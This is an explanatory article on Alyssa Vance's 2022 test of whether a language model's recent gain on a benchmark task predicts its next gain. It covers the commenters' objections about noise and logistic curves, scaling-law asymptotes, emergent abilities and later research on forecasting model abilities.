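# Alyssa Vance on the predictability of AI progress and AI risk

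## Vance's 2022 test of whether progress on a task predicts further progress

Alyssa Vance is an AI engineer who writes on the EA Forum, X, and the discussion forum LessWrong, where they post as alyssavance. In May 2022, Vance tested whether a language model's recent improvement on a task predicts how much the next model will improve on it, and found almost no relationship.

A puzzle in spring 2022 prompted the test. One measure of language models improved very regularly as developers made the models bigger, but the bigger models' abilities kept surprising people who followed the field.

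### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has 7 billion. A model's loss is its average error in predicting text, and lower is better.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a simple curve as they increased the parameters, the training data or the computation. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. For parameters alone, theirs is

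L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant of roughly 88 trillion. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Each doubling therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or several hundred million.

Loss alone does not show whether a model can add numbers or pass a law exam, so researchers use benchmark tasks, which are fixed sets of questions on one subject or skill, and usually report the percentage a model gets right. These scores were much less regular than loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13B version got 8%, and the 175B version got 80%. The paper compared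 the situation to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any particular day.

By mid-May 2022 Vance could list seven systems from the previous two months whose abilities had surprised people, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Vance wondered whether, if loss followed a scaling law, performance on each task also followed its own curve. If so, a forecaster could extend a task's curve to estimate how large a model would have to be to match human performance.

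### How the test worked

Vance published the result on LessWrong on 15 May 2022, under the title *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* All the scores came from tables that DeepMind and Google had already published, and Vance ran a linear regression on them in a spreadsheet.

Vance took three models, here called small, medium and large. For each task, Vance calculated the gain in score from the small model to the medium one, and from the medium model to the large one. They then plotted each task as a point, with the first gain on one axis and the second on the other, and fitted a straight line through the points. If progress on a task tends to continue, the line should slope upward, because tasks with a large first gain should also have a large second gain.

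The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1, where one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, to 1, where they rise together in exact proportion. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line based on the other explains. Vance could have calculated each task's second gain exactly from its first if R² were 1, but at 0 the line would predict no better than using the average second gain for every task.

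The first data came from Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, who described a family of six DeepMind models running from 44 million parameters to 280 billion. The largest is called Gopher. DeepMind trained all six on the same amount of text, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of size. Vance's small model was apparently the one with 417 million parameters, the medium one had 7.1 billion, and the large one was Gopher itself. Three tasks from the published table show what went into the graph:

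| Task | 417M | 7.1B | 280B | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel Concepts | 13.6% | 36.4% | 59.1% | +22.7 | +22.7 |
| GRE Reading Comprehension | 27.3% | 50.0% | 27.3% | +22.7 | −22.7 |
| Riddle Sense | 34.1% | 22.7% | 68.2% | −11.4 | +45.5 |

Forecasting would be easy if tasks improved like Novel Concepts, where scores rose by the same amount twice. Scores on GRE Reading Comprehension rose just as much at first, then lost the entire gain. Scores on Riddle Sense fell before making one of the biggest jumps in the table.

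A straight line fitted to all 62 tasks in that table predicts a second gain of about 12 points plus roughly a quarter of the first gain. It predicts about 17 points for Novel Concepts, which is 6 too low, and about 17 for GRE Reading Comprehension, which is 40 too high. For Riddle Sense it predicts 9 points, but the actual gain was 45.

### The comparisons

Those 62 tasks come from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), a collection of more than 160 tasks designed to test what language models can do. Rae and colleagues kept English multiple-choice tasks, which have two to 34 answer choices per question. The subjects include causal judgment, Hindu mythology, logic puzzles and detecting dark humor.

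Vance's other main benchmark was MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They built it from practice exams and similar material, with at least 100 test questions in each of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

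One of the surprises was also on MMLU. The 7.1B model averaged 29.5%, barely better than guessing, while Gopher averaged 60.0%. Rae and colleagues report that 77 forecasters had predicted, on average, a best score of 57.1% for June 2022, which Gopher exceeded in December 2021.

The table below gives the R² for each comparison. Vance stated the figure for PaLM on BIG-bench. The Gopher and Chinchilla figures are calculated from the task scores in DeepMind's papers. The first MMLU row covers 46 of the 57 subjects.

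| Models, in order | Benchmark | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher family: 417M, 7.1B, 280B | BIG-bench | about 0.02 |
| Gopher family: 417M, 7.1B, 280B | MMLU | about 0.00 |
| 7.1B, Gopher, Chinchilla | BIG-bench | about 0.00 |
| 7.1B, Gopher, Chinchilla | MMLU | about 0.04 |
| PaLM: 8B, 62B, 540B | BIG-bench | 0.04 |
| PaLM: 8B, 62B, 540B | 30 language-understanding tasks | no figure in the text; "the same thing" |

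In the Chinchilla rows, the second gain comes from a better way of training, with no increase in size. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number. DeepMind trained it with the same amount of computation as Gopher but on more text.

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks, but Gopher's gains over the 7.1B model poorly predicted which ones. On Dark Humor Detection, Gopher scored 23 points higher than the 7.1B model, but Chinchilla scored 17 points lower than Gopher. On Odd One Out, Gopher gained 13 points, and Chinchilla gained another 38.

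Vance repeated the test on models from a different company after Google announced PaLM in April 2022. Google had not yet published PaLM's full BIG-bench results, so Vance could not compare it directly with Gopher or Chinchilla and instead compared PaLM's three sizes with each other.

The last row of the table covers more conventional language tests. Vance counted 30 English tasks, while Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, counted 29. The tasks include answering factual questions, completing sentences, reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning, and judging whether one statement follows from another. They matter to the argument because researchers had used many of them for years, while BIG-bench was new and deliberately odd. Vance saw no relationship between earlier and later progress on these tasks either.

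An R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.2. With around 60 tasks, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation that large fairly often by chance, so the difference between 0.04 and zero is weak evidence of a relationship. Vance also told commenters that the correlation stayed at zero with other smaller models, with averages of several smaller models, and with the extreme values removed.

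### Two explanations that did not seem to fit

Vance found no positive correlation between a task's first gain and its second. Before doing the analysis, Vance had assumed that some tasks are easy for language models and improve quickly, while others are hard and improve slowly. If so, a large first gain would suggest an easy task, which should then have a large second gain, and the correlation would be positive with some scatter.

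The other theory was that tasks are all about equally difficult and that differences between them are mostly noise. Two training runs of the same model would not get identical scores, and a model can do unusually well on a short test by luck. This theory predicts a negative correlation between the two gains, because the medium model's score is the end point of the first and the starting point of the second. If the medium model scores 5 points above its true level on some task by luck, that adds 5 points to the first gain and takes 5 points off the second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, where an unusually high or low noisy score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Vance did not find a negative correlation in the main comparisons either.

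They noticed that the two effects could cancel out, one raising the correlation and the other lowering it, but thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel so exactly every time. Several commenters thought that noise, or S-shaped progress on each task, could still explain the result.

Vance then asked whether task performance might behave like a stock market index. Their technical term was "submartingale", a quantity whose expected next value is at least as high as its present one. An index can drift upward over the years even though its latest movement doesn't help predict the next. They also compared task performance to company profits, where, as they read the literature, fast recent growth does not predict fast future growth. Neither comparison gives a cause for the pattern, and Vance said they were not sure how to interpret the results.

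### Later edits

Vance edited the post three times. The first edit added a spreadsheet with the raw scores, so that readers could run their own analyses.

The second addressed an objection to using percentages. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both 9 points, but the latter removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. Several commenters suggested using logits instead. The logit of a score p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the first rise is worth about 0.4 and the second about 2.4. Vance converted the Gopher scores to logits and still got a correlation of about zero. For MMLU, they also tried first subtracting 14 points from every score to allow for the floor that guessing creates, which made no difference.

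In the third edit, Vance noted that the correlation turns negative among the smaller Gopher models, as a commenter named Tamay had pointed out. In the published scores, the correlation between the gain from 417M to 1.4B parameters and the gain from 1.4B to 7.1B is about −0.6 on MMLU, but only about −0.1 on BIG-bench. On MMLU's High School Statistics task, for example, scores fell from 38.4% to 25.5% and then rose to 47.2% as model size increased.

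Vance tentatively suggested that models this small gain nothing from extra size on these tasks, so the differences between their scores are noise. The MMLU correlation fits this explanation. The small models were close to guessing on MMLU, and if their scores were only random error, equally large for all three models, the expected correlation would be −0.5. The weak BIG-bench correlation fits less well.

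### What Vance claimed

Vance wrote that recent improvement on a task gives "exactly zero predictive power" for how much the next model will improve on it. The title is broader, as is the opening, where Vance asks whether anyone could forecast AI progress from curves for individual tasks and answers no. The data only address whether one gain on a task predicts the next gain on that task, for a few models whose scores DeepMind and Google had published by May 2022.

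Overall progress was much more regular. From 7.1B to Gopher, scores rose on 52 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, so a prediction that any given task would improve would usually have been right. Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM's average score over 58 BIG-bench tasks rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the model's size. A forecaster could extend that line to predict the average score of a larger model, but not which tasks would account for the gains.

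Even loss was not perfectly regular at this scale. Rae and colleagues found that it followed a scaling law fairly well from 417M to 7.1B parameters, but that Gopher's loss deviated noticeably from it. They thought either Gopher had not trained for long enough or the law changes at that size.

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance did not forecast when AI would reach any particular level or draw conclusions about risk or governance. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, selecting it for a wider readership. In their notice, they praised Vance's empirical work and the commenters who had gone through the data themselves and looked for other ways to read it.

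## What a correlation near zero can and cannot show

Vance found almost no correlation between a task's last gain and its next one, and took this to mean that nobody could forecast AI progress from the curves of individual tasks. That conclusion follows only if the test would have detected a pattern that existed. Many comments under *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* were about whether the test met this condition.

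### Gwern's objections

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought a regression on pairs of models was not very informative, partly because it used percentage scores. Gwern expected scores to be near 0% or 100% most of the time, because solved tasks stay solved and researchers then build harder ones on which every model starts near zero. A percentage scale compresses the differences between models at both ends. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the similar point that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so a benchmark can only compare models in the middle of its range.

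Vance replied with the logit version and the correction for guessing on MMLU, and neither changed the result. Few scores were above 90%, so Vance doubted that they were running out of room to improve. That seems right, but the correction for guessing was only partial. Vance subtracted 14 points, the lowest score in the data, while guessing earns 25, so a model that only guessed would still have had about 11 points left.

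Gwern's second objection was that the scores are noisy. The same models would get different scores if someone rewrote a task with new questions. A model's scores would also change if its developer retrained it with a different random seed, which sets things like the initial parameters and the order of the training data.

Some of the tasks were very short. Rae and colleagues list scores on GRE Reading Comprehension that move in steps of 1/22, which suggests a test of 22 questions. Gopher's 23-point loss on it would then be a difference of five answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes the same problem on newer mathematics tests with 30 or 40 questions, where one answer moves the score by about 3 points. MMLU subjects are longer, but one commenter noted that they range from around 100 questions to 1,534. If a model gets half the answers right, chance in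 the selection of questions gives its score a standard deviation of 5 points with 100 questions and 1.3 points with 1,534.

Later experiments have measured the noise from training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between repeated training runs that differed only in their seed was roughly twice the sampling error of the 1,000-question benchmark. Those runs adapted an existing model, so the ratio could be different for a model trained from scratch. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained models from scratch in *Signal and Noise* (2025), and accuracy on one science test varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last stretch of training. They also used small models to predict a 13B model's scores on 30 tasks, and the prediction error tended to be larger for tasks with noisier scores (R² = 0.43).

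Gwern also argued that Vance's 62 data points should count as one observation, because they all came from the same three models. Splitting the tasks into individual questions would give thousands of points, but no more information about whether other models behave the same way.

Vance answered that the tasks were not arbitrary groupings. One BIG-bench task is to judge whether a sentence describes a cause or a correlation, and another is to do simple sums, so questions within a task have much more in common than questions picked at random. This justifies treating tasks as units, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because anything unusual that happened when DeepMind trained Gopher could affect every point on the graph. Vance did try other models, but the Chinchilla comparison reuses both Gopher and the 7.1B model, so PaLM is the only fully separate check.

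### What noise does to the correlation

Vance's main reply on noise was a simulation of 60 imaginary tasks, in which Vance varied how much the tasks' true rates of improvement differed relative to the noise in each score. Heavy noise produced a negative correlation, and Vance wrote that it was "pretty unusual to get exactly zero". Noise alone therefore could not explain the result.

A little algebra shows why. Let G1 and G2 be a task's true gains, and let eS, eM and eL be the errors in the small, medium and large models' scores. The measured gains are

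D1 = G1 + eM − eS

D2 = G2 + eL − eM

The shared error, eM, has opposite signs in the two. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true gains, then

Cov(D1, D2) = Cov(G1, G2) − Var(eM)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to be above average together, and the variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation. This is where the −0.5 expected from pure noise comes from. If the models do not really differ and every score has error variance v, the covariance is −v and each measured gain has variance 2v.

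Economists had found the same problem in school test scores. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger explain that successive changes in a school's score should have a correlation of −0.5 if the scores are pure noise and 0 if all the changes are permanent. They estimated a correlation of −0.37 for fourth-grade mathematics in North Carolina and concluded that about 74% of the variance in the changes was temporary.

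If the scores are noisy, permanent changes alone are not enough to produce a correlation of zero. The measured covariance is zero only if Cov(G1, G2) equals Var(eM), so tasks with large true gains in the first step must also tend to have large true gains in the second. A commenter argued to Vance that a correlation near zero therefore already implied some momentum, with just enough signal to counteract the noise.

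The measured correlation can be low even when true gains have substantial momentum. For illustration, suppose each task has 100 questions and the models get about half of them right, so the error variance of each score is 25 squared points. Suppose also that true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the first and second true gains have a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 50. The measured covariance is then 50 − 25 = 25, and each measured gain has a variance of 100 + 25 + 25 = 150. The measured correlation is 25/150, or about 0.17, and R² is about 0.03. True first gains explain a quarter of the variation in true second gains, but a graph of the measured gains would look like most of Vance's.

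The table repeats the calculation for tests of different lengths. The true correlation is 0.5 in every row.

| Questions per task | Error variance per score | Measured r | Measured R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 6.25 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| No error | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

### Whether the two effects canceled

Momentum and noise don't have to cancel exactly for a correlation to look like zero. Vance doubted that they would cancel exactly every time, but with only about 60 tasks, all the correlations in the table for 25 to 100 questions would be indistinguishable from zero. The comparisons also share models, so their agreement is less of a coincidence than it seems.

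The published scores put a rough limit on how much noise there was. The changes in BIG-bench scores between the 417M and 1.4B models have a variance of about 44 squared points. Even if all of that was error, each score's error variance would average about 22, assuming that errors are similar at every model size. The measured correlation in Vance's first BIG-bench comparison is about 0.15, and correcting for the maximum noise raises it to about 0.5. The true R² could therefore be anything from 0.02, if there was no noise, to a little over 0.25, before allowing for the small number of tasks.

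A cleaner test compares two gains that have no score in common, so that no shared error pushes them in opposite directions. Linn and Haug (2002) did this for Colorado schools and found a near-zero correlation between the gains from the first year to the second and those from the third to the fourth. For Gopher's BIG-bench tasks, the correlation between the gain from 417M to 1.4B and the gain from 7.1B to 280B is about 0.1. The correlation is still small without the shared error, which is some evidence for Vance's view, but not strong evidence. Noise also pulls this correlation toward zero, and the average score rose by only about 1 point from 417M to 1.4B, so there was little real progress to continue.

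MMLU needs a different explanation because the 7.1B model barely beat guessing on it. The first gain was therefore mostly noise, and by Vance's reasoning the correlation should have been negative. A commenter replied that regression to the mean would be hard to see because the jump to Gopher was so much larger. Gopher gained less than 1 point over the 7.1B model on High School Mathematics but 56 on Marketing. Suppose, again for illustration, that the first gain is entirely noise, with an error variance of 25 per score, and that the true second gains have a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation is then −25/√(50 × 450), or about −0.17. With 57 subjects, this is hard to distinguish from zero, so the MMLU result is consistent with a first gain that was pure noise. The argument that a zero correlation implies momentum is stronger for BIG-bench.

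### Logistic curves

Several commenters thought that progress on each task could be smooth and still give Vance's result. They expected it to follow a logistic curve:

p(x) = c / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here p is the score, x is the logarithm of model size, c is the height of the plateau, k is the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint of the rise. If every task has its own midpoint, models of widely different sizes will often land on either side of a task's rise. A forecaster would then see a flat line followed by a sudden jump, although models closer together in size would show a smooth climb.

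One long comment applied this idea to the scores by eye. On the PaLM tasks, its author saw some curves that were still climbing and at least one that was nearly finished. Another commenter condensed the argument into three states: a model can be floundering at a task, learning it fast, or on the plateau. Assuming that a larger model is never in an earlier state than a smaller one, a task can take ten paths through the three models. The commenter assigned an expected correlation to each:

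| Small model | Medium model | Large model | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floundering | Floundering | Floundering | Slightly negative |
| Plateau | Plateau | Plateau | Slightly negative |
| Floundering | Floundering | Learning | Zero |
| Floundering | Floundering | Plateau | Zero |
| Floundering | Plateau | Plateau | Zero |
| Learning | Plateau | Plateau | Zero |
| Floundering | Learning | Learning | Positive |
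| Floundering | Learning | Plateau | Positive |
| Learning | Learning | Learning | Positive |
| Learning | Learning | Plateau | Positive |

All four positive paths have the medium model in the learning state. If the rise is short, two models in a row will rarely both be in that state, which removes three of the four. That leaves the path from floundering through learning to plateau, the four zeros and the two slight negatives, which the commenter expected to average out to around zero or slightly above. Whoever wrote the long comment endorsed this version, but Vance did not.

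The commenter assumed that a model big enough to reach the plateau is rarely more than 100 times the size of one that has started to learn, but the argument works only if most rises are considerably steeper than that. The 7.1B model is 17 times the size of the 417M model, and Gopher is 39 times the size of the 7.1B model, so a hundredfold rise could easily include two neighboring models. PaLM's models are even closer in size, each eight or nine times as big as the one before.

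A correlation across tasks also depends on how the groups differ from each other, so averaging over the paths does not give the correlation. Suppose one task in ten jumps 40 points in the first step, four in ten jump 40 points in the second, and the rest never move. A jump in the first step rules out one in the second, so the correlation is about −0.27. Sudden jumps on their own therefore tend to make the correlation negative. Another commenter started to work out the correlation for logistic curves with random midpoints and slopes, and decided that it could be positive or negative depending on the details. This left them less confident that the curves explained the near-zero correlation, and they thought noise might explain it after all.

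Vance replied that using logits should have changed the result if scores were flattening out near 100%. This is a good test of the simplest version of the theory. If a curve runs from 0% to 100%, its logit is the straight line k(x − x₀), so steep tasks should gain more in both steps and the correlation should be positive. Vance found no such correlation. The test is weaker for curves that start at the guessing level or stop short of 100%, because their logits are not straight. One commenter adjusted the logits for a floor and a ceiling on PaLM's conventional language tasks and got a little more predictive power, though it was "still confusingly low".

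### The inference to fast takeoff

The commenter who counted the paths concluded that if progress is logistic and the correlation is zero, doing a task at all must be nearly as hard as doing it as well as possible. They took this as evidence for a fast takeoff, a rapid jump to very capable AI.

This assumes that short rises caused the near-zero correlation, but noise and guessing can also produce one. "Nearly" is also loose, since these models are too far apart in size to distinguish a sudden rise from one spread over a tenfold increase in parameters. Even if performance on each task did rise suddenly, a general jump would follow only if many tasks rose at the same model size. Jumps at different sizes can add up to gradual improvement, and PaLM's average score did rise steadily with size.

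Arguments for fast takeoff are usually based on the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, and a steep curve on a multiple-choice test has little bearing on that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes takeoff as a feedback loop in which this speedup happens either gradually or suddenly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether the feedback could overcome diminishing returns to research.

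### Other analyses of the same scores

Tamay, the commenter who pointed out the negative correlation among the smaller Gopher models, plotted reductions in the logarithm of the error rate. On this scale, going from 10% wrong to 1% wrong counts as much as going from 100% to 10%. Tamay found a much tighter relationship than Vance had, especially among the smaller models, and a large correlation even without logarithms. Vance asked whether this was just regression to the mean between models too small to differ. Tamay wasn't sure, and said logarithms might be amplifying the noise. A forecaster can use a negative correlation to predict that an unusually large gain will partly reverse, but it is little help in predicting the longer-term trend in performance on the task.

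Another commenter thought the PaLM results looked positively correlated, particularly with logits or error rates, but gave no figures. A third tried to predict the large model's accuracy directly from the smaller models' MMLU scores in the Chinchilla paper. The three smaller models' scores together explained 8% of the variance, and the second-largest model's score alone explained 7%. The commenter first took this as support for Vance, then pointed out that the smaller models were close to chance, so their scores contained little information for predicting the large model's. Epoch AI's *What AI Can Currently Do Is Not the Story* argues that extrapolating past progress is often more reliable once AI has some minimal competence at a task, and the smaller models had not reached that point on MMLU.

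BIG-bench gives a forecaster more information. Across the 62 tasks, the 7.1B model's scores have a correlation of about 0.64 with Gopher's, so they explain about 40% of the variation in Gopher's scores. Some of this correlation arises because tasks with fewer answer choices are easier to guess, but a forecaster could still use the 7.1B model's scores to predict roughly which tasks Gopher would do well on.

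Gopher's gains are harder to predict, but the medium (7.1B) model's score predicts them better than the previous gain does. The same commenter had suggested adding that score to the regression. On the BIG-bench data, the previous gain explains about 2% of the variation in Gopher's gains, the 7.1B model's score explains about 8%, and the two together explain about 14%. Two unrelated numbers would explain about 3% by chance. Low-scoring tasks tended to gain more, partly because they had more room to improve and partly because some of the low scores were bad luck. Even 14% is weak for a forecast, and the regression was fitted to the same tasks used to calculate that figure. Vance's test shows that extrapolating from a task's last gain is a poor way to predict its next one, but the same scores can be used to make somewhat better predictions.

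## How far later work has been able to forecast abilities

Vance tried to predict each task's next gain from a single earlier gain. Later researchers had scores from many more models, and some also used loss or scores on other tasks as predictors. They could forecast loss most reliably, averages over many tasks fairly reliably, and scores on single tasks least reliably.

### Loss

Even a forecast of loss depends on which formula the forecaster extends. Vance wrote about this in *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, published on 25 May 2022, ten days after the post on predictability. It compares the scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues with the one in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. Vance expressed both in terms of c, the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in training:

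Kaplan: L = 26.387 / 10^(0.05c)

Chinchilla: L = 1.69 + 514.5 / 10^(0.156c) + 560.2 / 10^(0.1512c)

| Training operations | Loss, Kaplan | Loss, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10^30 | 0.83 | 1.72 |

The curves nearly coincide at first, but at 10^30 operations the Kaplan loss is less than half the Chinchilla loss, because only the Chinchilla formula includes a constant, 1.69. In the Kaplan formula, ten times as much computation always cuts the whole loss by 11%, so the loss approaches zero. In the Chinchilla formula, only the other two terms shrink, so the loss never falls below 1.69. Researchers call this constant the irreducible loss, and it exists because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model could not know which name follows "my sister is called".

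Vance adjusted some terms to make the curves comparable, so their shapes matter more than the exact gap between them. Vance didn't find the result very surprising, since Kaplan and colleagues had predicted that their law could not continue indefinitely.

Vance suggested that the difference had gone mostly unnoticed. A commenter replied that people had discussed it a lot on LessWrong and Reddit when the Chinchilla paper came out. Another pointed to an earlier paper, by many of Kaplan's co-authors, that had separated reducible from irreducible loss. Vance added that paper to the post, noting that it did not seem to estimate the irreducible loss for language.

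The Chinchilla constant later turned out to be too low. DeepMind had fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colors in one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted the formula again. Their estimate of E was 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

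They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. DeepMind had also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28 in the paper, enough to bias the predictions noticeably. The new fit implied that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed DeepMind's advice on balancing model size and data.

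Vance's point about the shape of the curve still holds, because the corrected estimate of the lowest possible loss is even higher. But the correction shows how easily a long extrapolation can go wrong. At 10^26 operations, the Chinchilla curve in Vance's post gives a loss of 1.80, which is already below the corrected estimate.

Vance noted that even with a good forecast of loss, we still wouldn't know what a model can do. One commenter cited evidence that models keep getting better at some practical tasks as their loss approaches the constant, so abilities need not level off when loss does.

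### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which models' scores had not improved gradually with size. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

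One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The 175B-parameter version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. The 540B version of Google's PaLM later beat guessing without a major change of design. Size was not the only factor. The 62B version of PaLM beat guessing on 14 BIG-bench tasks where two much larger models, GPT-3 and Google's 137B LaMDA, had scored close to chance.

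In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the expected score is p^10. Suppose also that making the model ten times bigger halves its error rate per token:

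| Parameters | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% | 0.0% |
| 100 million | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10 billion | 90% | 34.9% |
| 100 billion | 95% | 59.9% |

The error rate falls by the same proportion at every step, but the score for whole answers is almost zero for the first two models and then climbs quickly. A forecaster who had the per-token scores could have predicted the rise.

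Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers improved even while their scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that some emergent tasks are multiple choice, so they don't require a model to get a long answer completely right.

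MMLU is one of those tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the metric explanation on MMLU and a second exam benchmark, C-Eval. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which penalizes confident wrong answers. All three measures improved only after loss fell below a certain level. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training.

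Even where the metric explains a jump, the jump can matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with 80% of its digits right. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether to call an ability emergent if it improves smoothly on a finer measure.

Vance's finding is about whether large gains tend to follow large gains, which is a separate question from whether abilities jump suddenly. If every task improved by between 5 and 15 points at each step and the amounts were unrelated, the correlation could be near zero with no sudden jumps at all. Sudden jumps could also produce a strong positive correlation, if some tasks jumped in the first step and kept climbing while the rest stayed flat. The metric objection doesn't explain Vance's Gopher results either, because those BIG-bench tasks were multiple choice and a model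 needed only one correct choice per question.

### Scores on single tasks

With enough data, most of the variation in BIG-bench scores is predictable. For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues gathered 56,143 results from 51 models in six families, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, on 313 tasks and subtasks. They trained several kinds of program to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid a random portion of the results, the best programs predicted the hidden scores with an R² above 0.95 and a typical error of less than 5 percentage points.

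This was a fairly easy test, because the program might have to predict a model's score with two worked examples after seeing the same model's scores on the same task with one and three. In a harder version, Ye and colleagues hid all the results of certain model families on certain tasks, and R² fell to 0.86. They also found larger models harder to predict, which is a problem for forecasting future models.

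These figures are compatible with Vance's because they describe scores, while Vance was predicting gains. Suppose that scores across tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that gains have a standard deviation of 5 points and are completely unpredictable. A forecaster who adds the average gain to every old score will predict the new scores with an R² of 1 − 25/650, or about 0.96, but cannot tell which tasks will improve most. The study therefore weakens the broad claim in Vance's title but not the narrower result about gains.

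Other researchers predicted a task from scores on different tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, took 77 publicly available models from 21 families and compared their scores on standard benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and programming. Three combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. They then used two equations:

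S ≈ θ log C + ν

logit(E) ≈ β·S + α

C is the amount of computation used in training, S is the set of general abilities, and E is the error rate on the task being forecast. The parameters θ and ν depend on the model family, because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. The parameters β and α depend only on the task, so a forecaster can estimate them from all families' data together.

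With this method, Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than the 7B version of Meta's Llama 2 to predict performance on several supposedly emergent tasks. With so many models to fill in the gaps between sizes, the apparent jumps turned out to be smooth S-shaped curves. By fitting the relationship only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks in several steps.

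This is good evidence that some individual abilities can be forecast, and it supports the commenters who thought Vance's models were too far apart in size to show the shape of each curve. The forecast differs in kind from Vance's, though, because it predicts GPT-4's performance as an agent from GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. Before a model exists, a forecaster has to estimate those scores from training computation, which requires knowing how efficiently the model's family uses that computation.

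A third approach is to predict task scores from loss or from the amount of computation. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, published in 2023, describes work by David Owen, who found that loss, as predicted by scaling laws, adequately explained performance on most of the tasks he considered. Owen used existing scores, so his result is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, but it still counts against Vance's broad claim. His analysis also used information about training data, which a comparison of model sizes leaves out.

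Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) provide the main evidence for Vance's view in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling and checked whether each task's score followed a simple trend as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to use, or had no visible trend.

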